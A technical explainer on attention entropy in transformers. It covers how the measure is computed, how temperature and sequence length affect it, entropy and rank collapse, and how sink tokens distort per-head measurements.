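# Attention entropy as a per-head diagnostic, and entropy collapse during transformer training

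## What attention entropy is

Attention entropy measures how widely an attention head spreads its weight over the tokens visible to it. Attention heads are small units, many of which make up part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. Tokens are the words and word fragments the model takes as input. For each token, a head assigns weights to the visible tokens and mixes information from them in those proportions. Attention entropy is close to zero when almost all the weight falls on a single token, and highest when every visible token gets an equal share.

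Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a trained network do, use attention entropy to distinguish focused heads from diffuse ones. Engineers plot it during training because a fall towards zero often accompanies sudden jumps in the training loss or divergence.

### How a head computes its weights

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built the transformer around a single operation. Inside the model each token has a vector, and a head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To process one token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every visible token and divides each result by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. These scaled dot products are the attention logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits a₁, …, aₙ into weights:

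αⱼ = exp(aⱼ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ)

The weights are positive and sum to 1. The head's output for the token is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a query has four visible tokens, with logits of 1.95, 0, 0 and 0. The exponential of 1.95 is about 7 and the exponential of 0 is 1, so the weights are about 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

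Dividing by √d keeps the gaps between logits from growing with the head dimension d. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. When d = 64, the standard deviation is 8, and two logits that differ by 8 give weights in a ratio of nearly 3,000 to 1. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large dot products push softmax into regions where its gradients are extremely small, which would make the head hard to train.

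Each attention layer in the original transformer ran eight heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and joined their outputs. A single head has to average everything it collects into one vector, whereas several heads can draw on different tokens for different purposes, so researchers usually measure entropy separately for each head.

Models that generate text from left to right also need a causal mask, which stops each token from attending to later ones. The mask sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, so softmax gives them a weight of zero. The first token can therefore attend only to itself, while the thousandth can attend to itself and the 999 tokens before it.

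### From weights to entropy

For one query with weights α₁, …, αₙ, attention entropy is the Shannon entropy of those weights:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ ln αⱼ

A weight of zero contributes nothing to the sum. H is 0 when one token has all the weight and ln n when all n tokens have weight 1/n. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. Some papers, including *Linear Log-Normal Attention with Unbiased Concentration* (Nahshan, Kampeas and Haleva, 2023), use base-2 logarithms, which give bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

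In the example above, the weight of 0.7 contributes 0.25 nats and the three weights of 0.1 contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. Four equal weights would give ln 4, or 1.39 nats. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture. It gives the effective token count, which is the number of equally weighted tokens that would have the same entropy. This count is 4 for the uniform weights and 2.6 for the uneven ones.

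Effective count has other definitions, which can give very different values, so a count is hard to interpret without its formula. *AdaRoPE* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how transformers encode position, mostly uses the reciprocal of the sum of squared weights. That version also runs from 1 for a single token to n for uniform attention, but it gives 1.9 for the example, where the entropy version gives 2.6. The gap widens when a head puts most of its weight on one token and spreads the rest over many others. If one token has 0.8 of the weight and a thousand others share the remaining 0.2 equally, the squared version gives 1.6 and the entropy version gives 6.6, because entropy is much more sensitive to many tiny weights.

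Heads in the same model differ widely, whichever formula is used. Wang and colleagues measured this in Meta's language model Llama-3-8B. They found a head in the first layer whose effective count was roughly a few hundred tokens and grew roughly in line with the length of the text. A head near the end of the network stayed between about 1 and 2 at every length they tried.

To get one number per head, researchers average H over the head's queries, and usually over many texts as well. H depends only on the sizes of the weights, not on which tokens receive them, so a head that always attends to the previous word and a head that picks out one name from ten pages earlier can both have zero entropy. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) likewise cautions that lower entropy in its own measurements means more concentrated attention, but does not establish that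 the attended positions are relevant.

### Temperature

The spread of the weights depends on how far apart the logits are. Temperature changes these gaps directly by dividing every logit by a positive number τ before softmax is applied. A temperature of 1 leaves the weights unchanged. The weights approach uniform as τ grows, and all the weight moves to the token with the largest logit as τ shrinks towards zero. The effect on the four-token example is as follows.

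| Temperature | Largest weight | Entropy (nats) | Effective token count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 1.27 | 3.6 |

Entropy rises with temperature for any set of logits, as long as they are not all equal, and there is an exact formula for the rate. Let Z be the sum of the terms exp(aⱼ/τ), and let μ be the average logit, with the attention weights as the probabilities. Since ln αⱼ = aⱼ/τ − ln Z, the definition of entropy becomes

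H = ln Z − μ/τ

Now differentiate with respect to τ. The term ln Z contributes −μ/τ². The term −μ/τ contributes +μ/τ², which cancels it, and also −(1/τ)·dμ/dτ, which remains. To find dμ/dτ, note that each weight changes at the rate αⱼ(μ − aⱼ)/τ², so tokens with above-average logits lose weight as the temperature rises and tokens with below-average logits gain it. Summing over the tokens gives dμ/dτ = −Var(a)/τ², and therefore

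dH/dτ = Var(a)/τ³

where Var(a) is the variance of the logits under the attention weights. A variance cannot be negative, and this one is zero only when all the logits are equal. Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, prove the identity in full, and *Jeva* (2026) derives it in a few lines by the route above. In bits the right-hand side gains a factor of 1/ln 2, which does not affect its sign. In the example the variance at τ = 1 is 0.80, so a small rise in temperature of 0.1 adds a little under 0.08 nats.

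Most transformers have no adjustable temperature, but the idea still applies to them. When training enlarges a head's queries and keys without changing their directions, it scales up the logits, which has the same effect as lowering τ. Nahshan and colleagues therefore define the temperature of ordinary attention as one over the standard deviation of its logits.

The identity assumes fixed logits, so it guarantees the direction of the entropy change only for a given head with given inputs. In a deep network, changing the temperature in one layer changes the inputs to the next, and therefore its logits. If the temperature changes in every head at once, the identity no longer guarantees the direction of the change in later layers.

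To make a model forget particular facts, Zare Zade and colleagues raised the attention temperature in every head. This produced a version of the model with flatter attention, which the original model then learned to imitate on the material to be forgotten. On a benchmark of questions about invented authors, the higher temperature made the factual words in the correct answers much less probable, while the probability of words such as "is" and "the" fell far less. Recall of facts therefore seems to depend on concentrated attention, but flattening attention in all the heads at once cannot show which heads it depends on.

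### Two kinds of collapse, and the sink token

Entropy collapse is a fall in attention entropy to near zero during training, so that each query attends almost entirely to one token. Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues named it in *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023). In rank collapse, the opposite failure, attention becomes nearly uniform, so every token receives almost the same average of the value vectors and the tokens' representations become alike. It is called rank collapse because a matrix whose rows are all copies of one non-zero row has rank one. Zhai and colleagues also distinguish the two by their gradients, which tend to be large in entropy collapse, whereas earlier work had linked rank collapse to vanishing gradients in the queries and keys.

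Giorlandino and Goldt (2025), in *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them*, traced both failures to choices made before training starts. In the limit of very long sequences, they found a sharp threshold in the scale of the initial query and key weights. Attention is close to uniform below this threshold, while above it attention concentrates on a few tokens in random, meaningless patterns. A model with near-uniform attention can still train, because residual connections add each layer's input back to its output, which helps keep the tokens distinct. In their analysis, models are trainable when the initial weights are small and the residual connections are strong. The 60-layer models that they initialised in either of the two failure regions did not train successfully.

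Attention entropy describes how one query spreads its weights, while rank collapse means that the outputs for different queries have become nearly identical. Rank collapse can therefore occur at low entropy as well as high. If every query put all its weight on the same token, entropy would be zero and the head would still produce the same output at every position. Detecting rank collapse requires measuring directly how similar the tokens have become. *Force without transmission* (2026) reports such experiments on small language models, with the rank of the last block measured every ten steps. Rank collapsed in these models, while a separate check found no entropy collapse.

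Sink tokens also make low entropy harder to interpret. A sink token, often the first in the text, receives much attention from many queries but adds little to the head's output. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common explanation, which is that softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head's attention has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant.

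### The other "entropy collapse"

In reinforcement learning research, "entropy collapse" refers instead to a fall in the entropy of the model's output, the probability distribution over the next token. Reinforcement learning rewards successful answers, which tends to concentrate probability on a few continuations, and the model stops trying alternatives. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with reinforcement learning. Its output entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and soon approached zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a slower case, in which a search agent's output entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

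Next-token entropy uses the same Shannon formula, but its probabilities range over the vocabulary instead of the tokens in the context. A model can be almost certain of its next word while its heads attend broadly, and the reverse is also possible. The two entropies are easy to confuse because some work on reinforcement learning measures attention entropy as well. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), for example, measures attention entropy after averaging the weights of all the heads in a layer, so its figures are not per-head values.

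### Why a low value gets two readings

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) used average entropy to separate focused from broad heads in BERT, a language model that was already trained and worked well. A sharp head (one with low attention entropy) in such a model got its pattern from successful training, so it is natural to guess that the head does a particular job. Wang and colleagues give this guess some theoretical support. They show, in a simplified setting, that a head needs a low and constant effective count to retrieve one item from a lengthening text, but a high and growing one to summarise the whole text.

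Zhai and colleagues studied models during training, where low entropy often came with an oscillating loss or divergence. At that stage, there is no final performance by which to judge a low-entropy head, and there is reason to worry about how training will continue. The derivative of an attention weight α with respect to its own logit is α(1 − α). This is 0.21 for a weight of 0.7 and about 0.001 for a weight of 0.999, so a head that puts nearly all its weight on the wrong token gets very little signal to move away from it. Yet the same head can be too sensitive for other queries. For keys of bounded length, *Jeva* derives an upper bound on how strongly a head's output can react to a change in its query, and this bound is proportional to 1/τ, where τ is the temperature. At low temperature, if two keys nearly tie for a query, a tiny update can switch the head's attention from one to the other.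 This may be part of why Zhai and colleagues saw large gradients where the derivative of softmax alone would suggest small ones.

Low entropy alone doesn't show that the prediction depends on a head or that training is going wrong. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, compares two first-layer heads with almost the same entropy, 0.22 and 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, and concludes that a head can attend selectively without the prediction depending on it. Nahshan and colleagues tracked a small language model with one head per layer and found that entropy fell to approximately zero in the middle layers but stayed high in the first layers. They interpreted this as the model learning to focus. If the loss had been jumping at the time, an engineer could reasonably have interpreted the same curve as entropy collapse.

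## Measuring entropy per head and allowing for sequence length

A head has a separate attention entropy for every query in every text, so a single figure for the head is an average that depends on which texts and queries are included. The basic procedure is to choose texts of equal length and query positions within them, compute the entropy of each query's weights, and then average the entropies. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) follow this order in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, a study of why later layers contribute little to language models. They average each head's entropy over all the queries in a text, then over heads and layers to get one number for the model. This number is convenient for comparing models, but it can give the same value for a model with half its heads sharp and half diffuse as for one whose heads all lie in between.

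### Averaging the entropies or averaging the weights

Averaging the heads' attention weights before computing entropy gives a different result from averaging their entropies. Suppose that, for the same query, one head puts all its weight on token A and another puts all its weight on token B. Each head has zero entropy, so their average entropy is zero. But their averaged weights are 0.5 on A and 0.5 on B, which gives an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, the same as a single head that splits its weight evenly between two tokens.

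The error always goes in this direction, because the entropy of a mixture is at least as large as the average entropy of its parts. The excess measures how much the heads differ in where they attend, and it can reach ln m for m heads, or almost 3.5 nats for a layer of 32 heads. The averaged weights in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* still suit its aim of sorting tokens by how much context the whole layer draws on.

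Averaging the weights over queries before computing entropy can distort the result even more. A head that always attends to the previous token has zero entropy at every query, but it attends to a different token each time. Over 1,000 queries its average weights are almost uniform, with an entropy of about 6.9 nats.

Even when the steps are done in the right order, an average may not match any individual query. If half of a head's queries have an effective token count of 1 and the other half have a count of 100, the exponential of the average entropy is 10 and the ordinary average of the counts is 50.5. A histogram, or just the 10th and 90th percentiles, would show that the head behaves in two different ways.

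### Early queries under a causal mask

Under a causal mask, the query at position i can attend to only i tokens, so its entropy cannot exceed ln i. The first query always has zero entropy, and the tenth can have at most about 2.3 nats. These early queries lower the average entropy of every head, even one that spreads its attention uniformly.

Over a text of n tokens, a head that spreads its weight evenly at every position has an average entropy of (ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln n)/n, which is about ln n − 1 for long texts. At 1,024 tokens the average is 5.94 nats, compared with 6.93 for the last query alone. Taking the exponential of the average gives an effective count of about 380 tokens, although the last query uses all 1,024. Dividing the average by ln 1,024 gives a normalised entropy of 0.86 for a head that should score 1.

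One remedy is to divide the entropy of each query i by its maximum, ln i, before averaging. This excludes the first query, whose normalised entropy would be zero divided by zero. Another is to average over only the late queries. Using the second half of the 1,024 tokens reduces the shortfall from 1 nat to 0.3. When two models are compared on the same texts and query positions, the early queries lower the maximum average entropy equally for both, so the comparison is valid without either remedy.

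### Entropy without the attention matrix

The formula for entropy seems to need all of a query's weights at once, but modern attention software, such as FlashAttention, doesn't store them. It processes the keys in blocks, keeping running totals and discarding the individual weights. At 131,072 tokens, the full matrix for one head would have about 17 billion entries.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, show how to compute entropy in the same streaming fashion. For each query, the program keeps three numbers: the largest logit so far, m; the sum Λ of exp(aⱼ − m); and the sum K of aⱼ exp(aⱼ − m). When a new logit a arrives, the new maximum m′ is the larger of m and a, and the two sums become

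Λ′ = Λ exp(m − m′) + exp(a − m′)

K′ = K exp(m − m′) + a exp(a − m′)

The factor exp(m − m′) converts the old sums to the new maximum. After the last key, the entropy is

H = m + ln Λ − K/Λ

At a temperature of 1, this is the expression ln Z − μ from the temperature derivation, because m + ln Λ is ln Z and K/Λ is the average logit μ. For the logits 1.95, 0, 0 and 0, the final sums are Λ = 1.43 and K = 1.95, which gives 0.94 nats, as before. The last line of Veličković and colleagues' printed derivation has the opposite sign, which would make entropy negative, so anyone copying it needs to reverse the sign.

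This takes memory proportional to the length of the text instead of its square. Veličković and colleagues ran layers with contexts of up to 131,072 tokens on a single node (one server, usually with several processors) of Nvidia A100 graphics processors, though they note that the method does not use the hardware's arithmetic efficiently. For monitoring, one can instead sample a few dozen query positions and compute only their rows, which takes less computation. In either case, precision matters most for very sharp heads with large logits, because the final step then subtracts two large and nearly equal numbers.

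### Why entropy rises with length

A longer text gives a head more tokens to spread its weight over, and softmax never gives a token with a finite logit exactly zero weight. To see how strong this effect is, take a query for which one token has a logit of 5 and the other n − 1 visible tokens have logits of 0. The weight on the leading token is

α = e⁵ / (e⁵ + n − 1)

Suppose one key has a logit of 5 and the other n − 1 keys have logits of 0. The first key's attention weight is α = e⁵/(e⁵ + n − 1). Since e⁵ is about 148, this key gets more attention than 99 others combined, but less than 9,999 others combined. The entropy is ln(e⁵ + n − 1) − 5α, again from H = ln Z − μ.

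| Visible tokens | Weight on the leader | Entropy (nats) | Effective token count | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 2.51 | 12 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 6.40 | 601 | 0.93 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9.15 | 9,432 | 0.99 |

In every row, the head scores one token 5 above all the others, yet its attention looks sharp at 10 tokens and almost uniform at 10,000. Dividing by ln n does not remove this dependence on length, because normalised entropy still rises from 0.15 to 0.99. The division removes only the growth of the maximum possible entropy, although *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* describes it as removing the mechanical growth of entropy with context length.

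The effect does not depend on the rivals having equal logits. Suppose all the logits lie within a range of width δ, however long the text becomes. Veličković and colleagues prove that every weight must then lie between e^(−δ)/n and e^δ/n, at a temperature of 1. No weight exceeds e^δ/n, so −ln αⱼ is at least ln n − δ for every token. Entropy is the weighted average of these terms, which gives

ln n − δ ≤ H ≤ ln n

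Dividing by ln n gives a normalised entropy of at least 1 − δ/ln n, which tends to 1 as n grows. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves the same limit and calls it complete dispersion.

Veličković and colleagues show that the logits stay within such a range in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, continuous layers and heads that attend to the whole text. Repeated averaging and continuous transformations of a finite set of starting vectors cannot produce arbitrarily large vectors. Position rules such as ALiBi can break this bound. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so the logits of distant tokens have no lower limit and a head's entropy can stay low in a text of any length. Vasylenko and colleagues instead replace softmax with entmax, which can give irrelevant tokens exactly zero weight. If only s tokens receive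 any weight, entropy cannot exceed ln s.

How soon dispersion sets in depends on δ, the spread of a head's logits. Veličković and colleagues fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured δ in every head. It averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. With a spread of 5.7 and 4,000 tokens, entropy must be at least 2.6 nats, or about 13 effective tokens. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, and at that spread the bound permits near-zero entropy up to about 2.6 million tokens. The theorem guarantees dispersion eventually, but not within the context lengths people use, so it is compatible with the head in Llama-3-8B whose effective count stayed between about 1 and 2 at every length tested.

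Dispersion affects behaviour in small models. Veličković and colleagues trained a model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% at 16 items to 53.8% at 1,024 and 12.4% at 16,384.

However, a head's entropy can rise without any change in the content it attends to. *Spread Too Thin* (Bruce, 2026) points out that repeating every key so that it appears k times raises entropy by exactly ln k but leaves the total weight on each part of the input unchanged. For example, the head above has an entropy of 2.51 at 100 tokens. Repeating every key 100 times gives a context of 10,000 tokens and an entropy of 7.12, whereas adding 9,900 new competing keys would give 9.15. Two texts of the same length can therefore dilute the same head's attention to very different degrees, so no correction based on length alone can be right for both.

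Bruce's measurements on real models lie close to the copying case. He tested six public vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token, at resolutions from 224 to 896 pixels, a sixteenfold increase in the number of patches. The entropy of the query that summarises the image rose by 0.98 to 1.00 nats for each unit increase in the logarithm of the patch count, while the top logit barely changed. A slope this close to 1 means the shortfall ln n − H stayed roughly constant. Normalised entropy would still have risen. For example, a head 1 nat below the maximum scores 0.81 at 196 patches and 0.88 at 3,136.

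### What each variant hides

Raw entropy and its several alternatives each stay constant under a different kind of change. Raw entropy suits a head that attends to a fixed number of tokens. If a head always divides its weight equally among 8 tokens, its entropy is 2.08 nats at any sequence length, but its normalised entropy falls from 0.45 in a sequence of 100 tokens to 0.23 in one of 10,000. The shortfall ln n − H suits a head that attends to a fixed proportion of the text.

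Normalised entropy stays constant as sequence length n changes only if the head's effective count grows as a fixed power of n. A value of 0.5 means an effective count of √n, which is 10 tokens out of 100 but 1,000 out of a million. Normalised entropy is therefore useful for comparing heads at one length, but equal values at different lengths do not mean that the heads attend equally broadly.

Rényi entropy is a family of measures that includes Shannon entropy. For an order β other than 1, it is

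H_β = ln(Σⱼ αⱼ^β) / (1 − β)

As β approaches 1, the Rényi entropy of order β becomes Shannon entropy. Higher orders give more influence to the largest weights. At order 2, the exponential of the entropy is the reciprocal of the sum of squared weights, which is the effective count Wang and colleagues mostly use. Physicists usually call the sum of squares the inverse participation ratio, but some authors use that name for its reciprocal, so the name is ambiguous without the formula. As the order grows without limit, the effective count approaches 1/α_max, where α_max is the largest weight.

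Top-k entropy is the entropy of the k largest weights after rescaling them to sum to 1. Fixed-position entropy uses only queries that can attend to a given number of tokens, such as the 100th query of every text. The next table shows these measures for the head with a lead of 5.

| Measure | 100 tokens | 10,000 tokens | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entropy | 2.51 | 9.15 | How many tokens the head could see |
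| Normalised entropy | 0.55 | 0.99 | The number of tokens in use |
| Shortfall, ln n − H | 2.09 | 0.06 | Whether the head uses few tokens or merely a small share of many |
| Top-10 entropy | 0.34 | 0.34 | All weight outside the ten largest |
| Order-2 effective count | 2.8 | 3,215 | Much of the tail of tiny weights |
| 1/α_max | 1.7 | 68 | Everything except the top token |
| Entropy at the 100th query | 2.51 | 2.51 | What happens later in the text |

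Top-10 entropy does not change at all as the sequence gets longer, but it ignores all weight outside the top ten tokens. At 10,000 tokens, those ten hold only 1.6% of the weight, and the measure does not show that the rest has gone elsewhere. Reports of top-10 entropy therefore need to include the retained weight.

A conclusion is more reliable if it holds under several of these measures. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* finds that tokens from the low and high ends of the entropy range remain separate under raw, top-k and fixed-position variants. Measures of attention distance were less stable, so the paper interprets low entropy as a sign of concentrated attention rather than local attention.

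### Gap counting and the right temperature

Engineers can change the head so that its attention disperses less, instead of correcting the measurement for length. Multiplying the logits by a factor that grows with the sequence length n is equivalent to lowering the temperature for longer texts. It is difficult to choose how fast the factor should grow. Published analyses and methods imply growth as √(log n), log n, or (log n)².

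Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain the disagreement by counting close competitors. For one query, let N(t) be the number of tokens whose logits lie within t of the largest, including the largest itself. If the factor is β, a token that trails by t gets e^(−βt) times the leader's weight. The outcome depends on whether this discount shrinks faster than the number of competitors grows. Hayase and Karakida define the critical scale as

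Λ = the maximum over t > 0 of ln N(t) / t

which is the smallest number for which N(t) never exceeds e^(Λt). This Λ is unrelated to the running sum in the streaming algorithm.

They prove that entropy tends to zero if β grows faster than Λ as the context lengthens. The sum of all the weights, divided by the largest weight, is at most β/(β − Λ). This bound tends to 1 when β is much larger than Λ, so the other tokens receive almost no weight. If β grows more slowly than Λ, the difference between the two largest weights tends to zero instead. At the gap t* where the maximum occurs, there are e^(Λt*) tokens, which together carry at least e^((Λ − β)t*) times the largest weight. Either their combined weight far exceeds the largest weight, or their individual weights nearly equal it. Attention becomes nearly uniform over the whole text only if the number of tokens within t* of the top-scoring token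 also grows without limit.

Hayase and Karakida call the first outcome entropy collapse, but they mean a limit as the context gets longer, for a given set of logits. The theorem does not describe a model during training.

For the head with a lead of 5, N(t) is 1 until t reaches 5 and then jumps to n, so the critical scale is Λ = ln n / 5. That is 0.92 at 100 tokens and 1.84 at 10,000. Ordinary attention has β = 1, which is just above the critical scale at 100 tokens and well below it at 10,000, so the leader's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.015. If β were equal to Λ, the leader would hold about half the weight at any length.

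The competing rules follow from different assumptions about N(t). If the gap between the largest logit and the rest stays fixed, as in this example, Λ grows like log n. Scalable-Softmax and the language model Qwen use multipliers of this kind. If the logits are independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the largest and a typical one grows like √log n, and Λ grows only like √log n. Giorlandino and Goldt conjectured that rate for randomly initialised models. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, scales both the queries and the keys by a factor that grows with log n, which multiplies the logits by the square of that factor.

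These rules have very different effects. Suppose each one leaves the example head unchanged at 100 tokens and scales its logits at 10,000 tokens.

| Growth of the factor | Factor at 10,000 tokens | Weight on the leader | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.015 | 9.15 |
| √log n | 1.41 | 0.11 | 8.58 |
| log n | 2 | 0.69 | 3.50 |
| (log n)² | 4 | over 0.999 | below 0.001 |

A factor of 1.92 would keep the leader's weight at exactly 0.60. For one leader and equal rivals, Bruce derives the general formula 1 + ln(r₂/r₁)/g, where g is the leader's lead and the number of rivals grows from r₁ to r₂. A head with a larger lead therefore needs a smaller correction. The logarithmic rule is right for a head whose leader held half the weight at the original length.

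Hayase and Karakida tested their scale in two settings. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, trained with a window of 8,192 tokens, on texts of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, and tried factors that grew as different powers of log n. The model predicted text best with an exponent of 2.5 at the shorter length and 2 at the longer one. The critical scale, measured from the attention logits alone, had exponents of about 2.3 and 1.75. They also trained a 124-million-parameter GPT model on 1,024-token texts, with a separate learned factor for every context length. The learned factors grew with exponents of 0.35 to 0.46, and the exponents measured from the model's logits were 0.52 to 0.69.

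The measured scale thus put each model on the correct side of 1 without a search over factors. The exact exponents are less reliable. Between 64 and 1,024 tokens, log n grows by a factor of only 1.67, a narrow range for fitting a power, and the Qwen measurements used only four books and five scientific papers. Hayase and Karakida also averaged over heads and layers, so a single exponent may hide large differences between heads. Their theory starts from given logits and cannot yet predict N(t) from a model's architecture or training data.

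Evidence from vision transformers favours log n, but only on average. For five classifiers at up to sixteen times their training token count, Bruce chose the factor that gave the best accuracy on calibration images. These factors rose with the ratio of logarithms at a slope of 0.945, where the logarithmic rule predicts 1 and the square-root rule predicts 0.454. The slopes for individual models ranged from 0.39 to 1.45. On separate images, the difference in accuracy between the two rules was too uncertain to show which was better. The logarithmic rule recovered part of the accuracy lost at high resolution in nearly all of the eleven classifiers he tested, but none returned to its original accuracy. In DeiT-S, the rule raised accuracy from 31.3% to 53.2%, compared with 79.9% at the training resolution.

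Another approach adjusts the temperature according to the entropy itself. Veličković and colleagues lowered the temperature for queries with entropy above 0.5 nats, using a curve they had fitted on the task of finding the largest item. This raised accuracy at 1,024 items from 53.8% to 57.7%. The same curve did not work well when they added it to an already trained Gemma model for text-based algorithm problems. Numbers in those problems often span several tokens, so attention should not concentrate on a single token. When they fine-tuned the model with the curve in place, it improved on nearly all the problems. A suitable entropy therefore depends on the task as well as the sequence length.

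### Heads need different corrections

The formula with g already implies that no single factor can suit every head in a model. The two Llama-3-8B heads that Wang and colleagues measured differ more fundamentally. The sharp head near the end of the network would need a correction if longer texts began to spread its attention, but keeping the entropy of the diffuse first-layer head constant could damage that head.

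Wang and colleagues' method, AdaRoPE, gives each head its own learned factor and its own settings for encoding position. The factor grows as a power of the logarithm of text length, and each head learns the exponent. In a model with 430 million parameters, average accuracy on seven language tests was 51.2% with the full method, 50.8% without the learned factors and 50.6% with a fixed logarithmic rule instead. These differences are small, but the fixed rule did no better than none.

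The gap was wider when Wang and colleagues extended a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and trained only the AdaRoPE settings. The score on a long-context benchmark was 15.8 with separate factors for each head and 10.0 with one shared schedule. Vasylenko and colleagues found similar variety when they let each head in a 120-million-parameter language model learn its own scaling at each position. A straight line in log n fitted many of the learned curves poorly.

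The sequence length used in training also affects how sharp the heads become. Muhtar and colleagues trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on sequences of 256 to 8,192 tokens, using the same total computation for each. The models trained on longer sequences had lower entropy at every evaluation length. By contrast, giving a fixed model longer text tends to raise its entropy. A plausible explanation is that training on long texts leads heads to produce larger gaps between logits, which protects them from dilution. Muhtar and colleagues' global average cannot show which heads changed. The models trained on longer sequences also took fewer training steps, so sequence length was not the only difference between the models.

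They also report attention sparsity, the fraction of weights below a threshold, but sequence length distorts this measure too. With a threshold of 0.001, uniform attention over 8,192 tokens counts as completely sparse, because every weight is about 0.0001. Entropy is better evidence that attention became more concentrated, because it does not count uniform attention as concentrated. Models with more concentrated attention did not always predict better. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was lowest for the models trained on 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, at about 14.5, and rose to 16.3 for the model trained on 8,192.

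### A reporting checklist

Another researcher can reproduce and compare a head's entropy only if the report gives the following details:

- The texts, how many there were, and their length in tokens. For comparisons across lengths, the report should state whether the longer texts contain new material, repeated material or padding.
- The query positions, and the number of tokens visible to each. Under a causal mask, this includes whether early queries are in the average.
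- The order of averaging. Per-head figures require entropy for each query first, with no averaging of weights over heads, queries or texts.
- The exact formula and the base of the logarithm. An effective count needs its order, and a top-k figure needs both k and the share of weight retained.
- Raw entropy alongside any normalised value, with the maximum used for normalisation.
- Any removal of tokens before the calculation, such as the first token, and whether the remaining weights were rescaled to sum to 1.
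- The temperature or length-dependent factor in force, since entropy has to come from the logits that the model's softmax actually receives.
- The length of the sequences used in training, especially when comparing different models.
- The spread across queries and texts as well as the mean, and results for at least two evaluation lengths if the conclusion is meant to hold beyond one.

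## Separating sink tokens from selective attention

A head that puts most of its weight on a sink token can have an entropy below 1 nat even if it spreads the rest evenly over a hundred other tokens. The low entropy then comes from the sink, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how the head weights the other tokens.

### Splitting the entropy

Let s be the weight that a query gives to the sink. The other tokens share the remaining 1 − s, and dividing their weights by 1 − s gives new weights πⱼ that sum to 1. Token j's original weight is therefore (1 − s)πⱼ, and its term in the entropy is

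−(1 − s)πⱼ ln[(1 − s)πⱼ] = −(1 − s)πⱼ ln(1 − s) − (1 − s)πⱼ ln πⱼ

Summing over these tokens and adding the sink's own term, −s ln s, gives

H = h(s) + (1 − s) H_rest

Here h(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) is the entropy of the choice "sink or not", and H_rest = −Σⱼ πⱼ ln πⱼ is the entropy among the remaining tokens. *Which Question Is Your Attention Metric Answering?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) proves the identity and recommends reporting s and H_rest instead of H.

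A head that puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token, the sink, and spreads the rest evenly over 100 others has an entropy of 0.79 nats, or an effective count of 2.2 tokens. The split between the sink and the other tokens contributes 0.33 nats, and the spread among the other tokens contributes 0.1 × ln 100, or 0.46. Removing the sink and renormalizing the remaining weights raises the entropy to 4.61 nats and the effective count to 100.

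If the same head put its remaining 0.1 on a single token, its total entropy would be 0.33 nats. With the sink's weight s fixed at 0.9, the way the head divides the remaining 0.1 among the other 100 tokens can change the total by at most 0.46 nats. Raising s from 0.9 to 0.95 has a similar effect, lowering the total from 0.79 to 0.43 even though the relative weights of the other tokens stay the same.

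Deleting the sink's term from the sum without rescaling the other weights gives 0.69 nats, which is neither the total entropy nor the entropy among the remaining tokens.

The effect is large in real models. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Cirone, 2026) measured average attention entropy in Meta's LLaMA models on educational web pages. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.21 nats with the first token included and 2.61 nats without it, or about 3.4 and 13.6 effective tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.40 and 2.42 nats. The larger model's attention therefore looks sharper than the smaller model's when the first token is included, but more diffuse when it is excluded.

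The identity holds for each query but not for averages, so the entropy has to be split before averaging. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the first token's average weight was 0.708. Combining that with the entropy of 2.61 over the other tokens gives a total of 1.37, but the measured total was 1.21.

Removing the sink can also reverse which of two heads has the higher entropy. Papamichalis and Ruane give an example with three tokens, where the first is the sink. Weights of 0.95, 0.025 and 0.025 have an entropy of 0.23, well below the 0.70 of weights 0.5, 0.4995 and 0.0005. Without the sink, the first set has an entropy of 0.69, the maximum for two tokens, and the second has 0.008. This reversal requires the heads to have different sink weights, because total entropy increases with H_rest when s is the same.

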